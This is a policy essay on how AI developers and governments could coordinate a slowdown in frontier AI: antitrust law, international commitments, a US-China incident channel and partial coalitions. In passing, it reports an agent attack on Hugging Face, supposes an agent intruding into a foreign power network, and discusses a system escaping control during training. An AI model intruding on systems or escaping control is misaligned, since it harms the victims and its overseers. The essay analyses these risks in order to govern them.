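The 1974 International Energy Program is a close precedent for what AI developers would need. In 1973, Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States and the Netherlands, and importing countries competed for what was left. The next year, sixteen countries signed an agreement to share oil in the next emergency and created the International Energy Agency to run it. Oil companies did not sign, although they owned or controlled most of the oil the countries had promised to share.

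Under the agreement, if the group loses at least 7% of its normal oil supply, each country must cut consumption by 7%, or by 10% if the loss reaches 12%. Countries also draw on emergency reserves and share what remains. If the agency's staff find that the loss has reached the threshold, the measures start unless a large majority of governments votes to stop them.

Suppose the group consists of two countries that each normally import 100 barrels a day. A crisis leaves one with 80 and the other with 100, so the group has lost 10%. Each cuts consumption to 93 barrels and takes 3 from its reserves, so each needs 90 barrels of imports. The second country must therefore give 10 barrels to the first.

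The companies have to move those ten barrels. To do so, they must tell the agency, and to some extent one another, where their cargoes are, and then settle who will supply which country. Without special permission, US courts could treat this as dividing up the market, which is illegal per se. Congress therefore gave the companies a defence in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. They could claim it only if they followed an agreement that the attorney general had approved and had not acted to injure competition. Antitrust officials could attend the meetings, and the companies generally had to keep full transcripts.

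The same cooperation needed European as well as American permission. The European Commission examined it under the rule that is now Article 101, exempted it for ten years in 1983, and renewed the exemption in 1994.

Governments never triggered the sharing system in its first 50 years, though they released reserves together several times. The precedent shows how to make coordination lawful but doesn't show how well companies would carry it out. Oil was also easier to measure than AI capabilities. An equivalent AI agreement would need a trigger as clear as a 7% loss of supply, such as a failed test run by independent experts.

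### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's request for US government support. That request is legally safe because, since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

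On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July showed how badly control could fail. In his view, an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement.

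The first step needs no agreement between rivals, and Anthropic committed to it alone. Amodei called some forms of the second step "legally challenging" without government support. Holland & Knight lists the limits he had in mind, including limits on the computing power used in training and on the use of AI to improve AI. He also wanted "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

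Other company heads replied within hours. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right". Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules while protected by an antitrust waiver.

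OpenAI did not think it needed a waiver. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He and Amodei may both be right, because talking about safety is usually lawful, while agreeing to limit training might not be.

The Trump administration was hostile to coordination. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel" (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). He was right that each company could lawfully slow down alone, but in the assurance game, a company that does so without a promise from its rival may lose the lead.

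On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some critics on the left agreed. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

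Within days of the essay, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that an illegal agreement to slow development would make their subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down but object to companies arranging it privately. They still have to prove an agreement, and executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily made one. But Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work gives the plaintiffs something to investigate.

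In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Later that month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) focused on two approaches that avoid the antitrust problem: legislation, including "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and steps Anthropic could take alone.

### Would governments' signatures help?

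A joint text like the Paris Call would not, by itself, make an unlawful agreement lawful. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to raise prices argued that federal officials knew about it. The Supreme Court said the companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", because Congress had laid down a formal procedure for granting it. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord does not protect the AI companies' regular meetings either, unless the government also approves them under a statute such as the Defense Production Act.

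European governments have even less freedom to grant exemptions. France cannot excuse Mistral from Article 101 by signing a declaration. To coordinate lawfully, the companies would have to meet the four conditions, or national law would have to leave them no choice.

A joint text could help the companies a little as evidence that they had a real safety purpose and acted openly. It could also hurt them, because a company that promises to slow down only if its rivals sign has put its agreement with them in writing, and that conditional promise is the one that would reassure those rivals. Governments could reduce this risk by promising in the same text a legal defence for specific safety measures, then enacting it in domestic law before the companies' promises took effect.

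## Can commitments work without the United States and China?

A government can shield developers from competition law, or order them to slow down, only if they are subject to its law. Most frontier developers are subject to American law, and most of the others to Chinese law. Neither government signed the Paris Call of November 2026 or endorsed the September call for control of frontier AI, so other countries have to decide how much to attempt without them.

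### Who has signed what

The table covers the main developers of large general-purpose models. Its column for the EU's code of practice shows which of them signed at the start, in 2025.

| Developer | Home state | Seoul Commitments | EU code | White House Accord | Paris Call (2026) | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helped draft |
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helped draft |
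| Google | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Helped draft |
| Meta | US | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not named |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | US | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | Not named |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Helped draft |
| Amazon | US | Yes | Yes | No | No | Helped draft |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | China | Yes | No | No | No | Not named |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent | China | No | No | No | No | Not named |
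| Mistral | France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |

The Ditchley Foundation listed no signatories to the principles, so the last column shows who helped draft them. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) also says only that they were "developed with" Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. For the accord, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names SpaceX, xAI's parent.

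Developers' shares of computing power give a rough idea of how much of the frontier each text covers. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. All five signed the Seoul Commitments and the White House Accord. Those that signed the whole EU code had 74% of the total, or 84% with SpaceXAI, which signed only part of the code. Those that helped draft the Dumfries House Principles also had 74%, and the two that signed the Paris Call had 48%.

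These shares leave out China, which had about 15% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data in March 2025. Its developers are closer to the frontier than that share suggests. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. That comparison uses Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, so it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

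Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul Commitments, the only one of the five texts with any known Chinese signatories. By the end of 2025, none of the three had published the safety framework it had promised.

### What the American government objects to

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accepted diplomacy but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The US also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI.

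This position dates back at least to the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. The Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists China as a signatory.

Trump mainly argues that regulation would slow American companies and help China take the lead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was still reluctant to add guardrails for this reason. By November he had softened a little. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also said of AI that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands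 for "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.) Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and President Xi Jinping would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

These statements are more consistent than they look. Trump objects to institutions in which many countries could vote on what American companies do, and a deal with China alone avoids that. The argument about losing ground applies only to limits that China escapes. If China verifiably accepted the same limit, neither country would fall behind the other. Governments face the same assurance game as companies here, and verification is again the hard part. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American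 lead gives Trump room to talk. But Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### What China offers

China presents itself as a supporter of international rules. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wants to host in Shanghai. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

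China's proposals would probably spread AI more widely and set some rules for its use, but they do not offer to slow its development or limit how capable it becomes. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% of the country to use AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI.

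Chinese companies have made safety promises too, mostly to a domestic audience. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compares these with the Seoul Commitments and finds similar and sometimes identical language. Both sets of companies promised to test their models by trying to make them misbehave, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety. The Chinese text is stronger on data security and includes a line on open-source models.

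However, unlike the Chinese text, the Seoul text centres on thresholds at which a company must act. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have thought such limits too restrictive at a time when it wanted to show support for its technology companies after several years of cracking down on them.

The Chinese promises may still matter more at home than a similar American pledge would. The industry alliance that organised them takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and an earlier pledge from the alliance contributed to China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But the companies promised nothing to anyone abroad, so this was not an international commitment. Singer hoped that more Chinese developers would also sign the Seoul text. MiniMax and 01.AI later did, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

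### The incident channel

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks. According to Stan, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for incidents. The White House's summary did not define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor who spoke to AFP, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

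The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November answered neither question in public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

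The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers more decisions but is harder to apply. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in one minute is "involved", and neither government has said whether that would be enough.

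Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. AI will compete for their attention with a trade truce that expires on 10 January and a dispute over chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, consultant George Chen expects farm trade to be easier to advance than AI. Since the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to address AI, any progress on it in Miami is more likely to come from the two leaders than from the summit's joint text.

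### Who would make the call?

When the American and Soviet governments set up their hotline in 1963, each controlled the weapons it might have to explain. With AI, the company usually learns of an incident before its government does. Suppose an American developer's agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network. The developer has to notice the intrusion, work out what the agent did and tell the US government, which then has to tell Beijing and persuade it that nobody ordered an attack. A channel between the two governments speeds up only the communication with Beijing. Australia did not learn of the June intrusion into its Medicare portal until September, and a faster line between governments would not have helped much if the American government did not know either.

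American law does little to speed up the earlier steps. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or be seriously hurt. But its definition of such an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that hurt nobody might not count. The White House Accord does not require companies to report incidents to the government. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so Beijing might hear sooner about a Chinese company's failure, at least if the company recognised it as one.

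Developers may also wait until they are very sure of a flaw before reporting it, given the June order to Anthropic.

Proof is another problem. In a passage from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* quoted by The Straits Times, researcher Christopher LaRoche calls a hotline "a step in the right direction" but finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The best evidence would be the developer's records of the agent's instructions and actions, but giving those to a rival government could reveal how the system works and how to attack it.

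The United States and China could each fix part of this problem by requiring their developers to report any intrusion into a foreign system within a day and to preserve the records. They could also agree in advance which records would count as proof of an accident. Even then, each government would have to take the other's calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

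### What a smaller coalition can do

Supporters of a partial coalition point to three sources of power: markets, chips and standards.

Market access is the best established option, since the EU can already withdraw an American or Chinese model from its market. It may reach more Chinese companies than the list of signatories suggests. Global Times reports that Amazon's cloud service offers Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and that Microsoft's offers DeepSeek's R1. European regulators could require cloud platforms to host only models with independent test results, without needing Beijing's consent. The rule would not cover anyone who downloaded a model's weights and ran them privately.

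Chips offer more leverage in theory, because the Netherlands signed the Paris Call and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. However, those machines contain American parts, so US export law can apply to them. The Dutch government has restricted sales to China at American urging, but using the same leverage against the United States would be much harder.

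The American government has fewer constraints. A rule it announced on 16 November requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through foreign data centres, but a similar licence could require the buyer to report large training runs. This power over China may weaken. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies were ordering few Nvidia H200 chips while they built their own, although he thought they were many years behind.

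Standards can spread to non-signatories, as the Chinese companies' borrowing from the Seoul text suggests. But those companies borrowed the less demanding parts and left out the thresholds for stopping.

### What it leaves out

The opposing view is that a coalition burdens its members and leaves most of the danger in place. Suppose, as an invented example, that six developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is then about 11.4%. If a coalition halves the risk at two of the six, the chance falls to 9.6%. Halving it at all six would bring it down to 5.9%, so covering a third of the developers achieves about a third of the possible benefit. But the benefit can disappear if customers move to the other four developers and these take fewer precautions in order to serve them. If the risk at each of the four rises from 2% to 2.5%, the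 total returns to 11.4%. A coalition therefore has to monitor how its rules affect developers outside it.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines supports both views. More than 160 countries joined after 1997, without the United States, China or Russia. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and for years the United States followed much of the treaty without being a member. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

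A coalition without the United States and China can reduce harm from models sold in its own markets and compensate victims there. It can do much less about a system that escapes control during training in California or Hangzhou. If the fear is that whoever first builds a far more capable system will lose control of it, restraining Mistral and Cohere would hardly change the outcome.

A coalition that included the United States but not China would be far stronger than one with neither. At the G7 summit in June, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, and Canada supported the idea, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) describes a related proposal for "trusted partners" to exchange innovations, partly to stop China from catching up. Access to the best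 models would be a real incentive to accept safety rules, but a coalition meant to stay ahead of China would give Beijing little reason to accept them. In September, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, asked instead for the United States, China, France and Canada to work together on regulation (Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*).

### What a company may not promise to foreigners

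Even a willing developer can promise other countries only what its home government allows. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. This is presumably why the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If Anthropic had promised Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uninterrupted access to Fable 5 for testing, it would have had to break that promise on the day of the order.

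Military work also limits what companies can promise. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company with classified work cannot tell a foreign government how the armed forces use its model, or report an incident on a classified network. The US government may also penalize a company for promising to limit military use. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

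Chinese developers face similar constraints. China's intelligence law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and its data security law forbids them to give foreign courts or police data stored in China without official approval. DeepSeek would therefore need Beijing's approval to keep a promise to open its records to foreign investigators.

Drafters could write "as far as the law allows" into every promise, but other countries would never know whether a silent company had nothing to report or was legally barred from reporting it. A better approach would be to exclude classified work explicitly and have the home state promise not to block named safety institutes from testing commercial models. Only the home state can make that promise, which limits what the developers' signatures on the Paris Call can achieve unless Washington signs too.

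### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December and will host the leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants them to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four proposed safeguards:

- humans stay in control of AI systems and can intervene;
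- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
- independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks;
- the public benefits from AI, for example in science and medicine.

AISI is expected to publish draft technical standards before the Miami summit. But common tests would not show whether a model is safe. The institute warned in a letter, which Burnham cited on 30 November, that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

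The G20 has the right members, including the United States, China and the EU, but it decides by consensus, so Washington or Beijing can block the compact. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that Britain is expected to avoid any substantive move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions suggested something close to a "coalition of the willing". That would be easier to agree on, but it would have all the weaknesses of a partial coalition.

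Burnham has said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions on AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Yet his government will seek the international agreement before it introduces its own AI law (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). Waiting avoids driving research abroad, but it also means Britain doesn't use the power it already has. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Parliament could require it to report incidents and admit independent testers there without asking the other G20 members.
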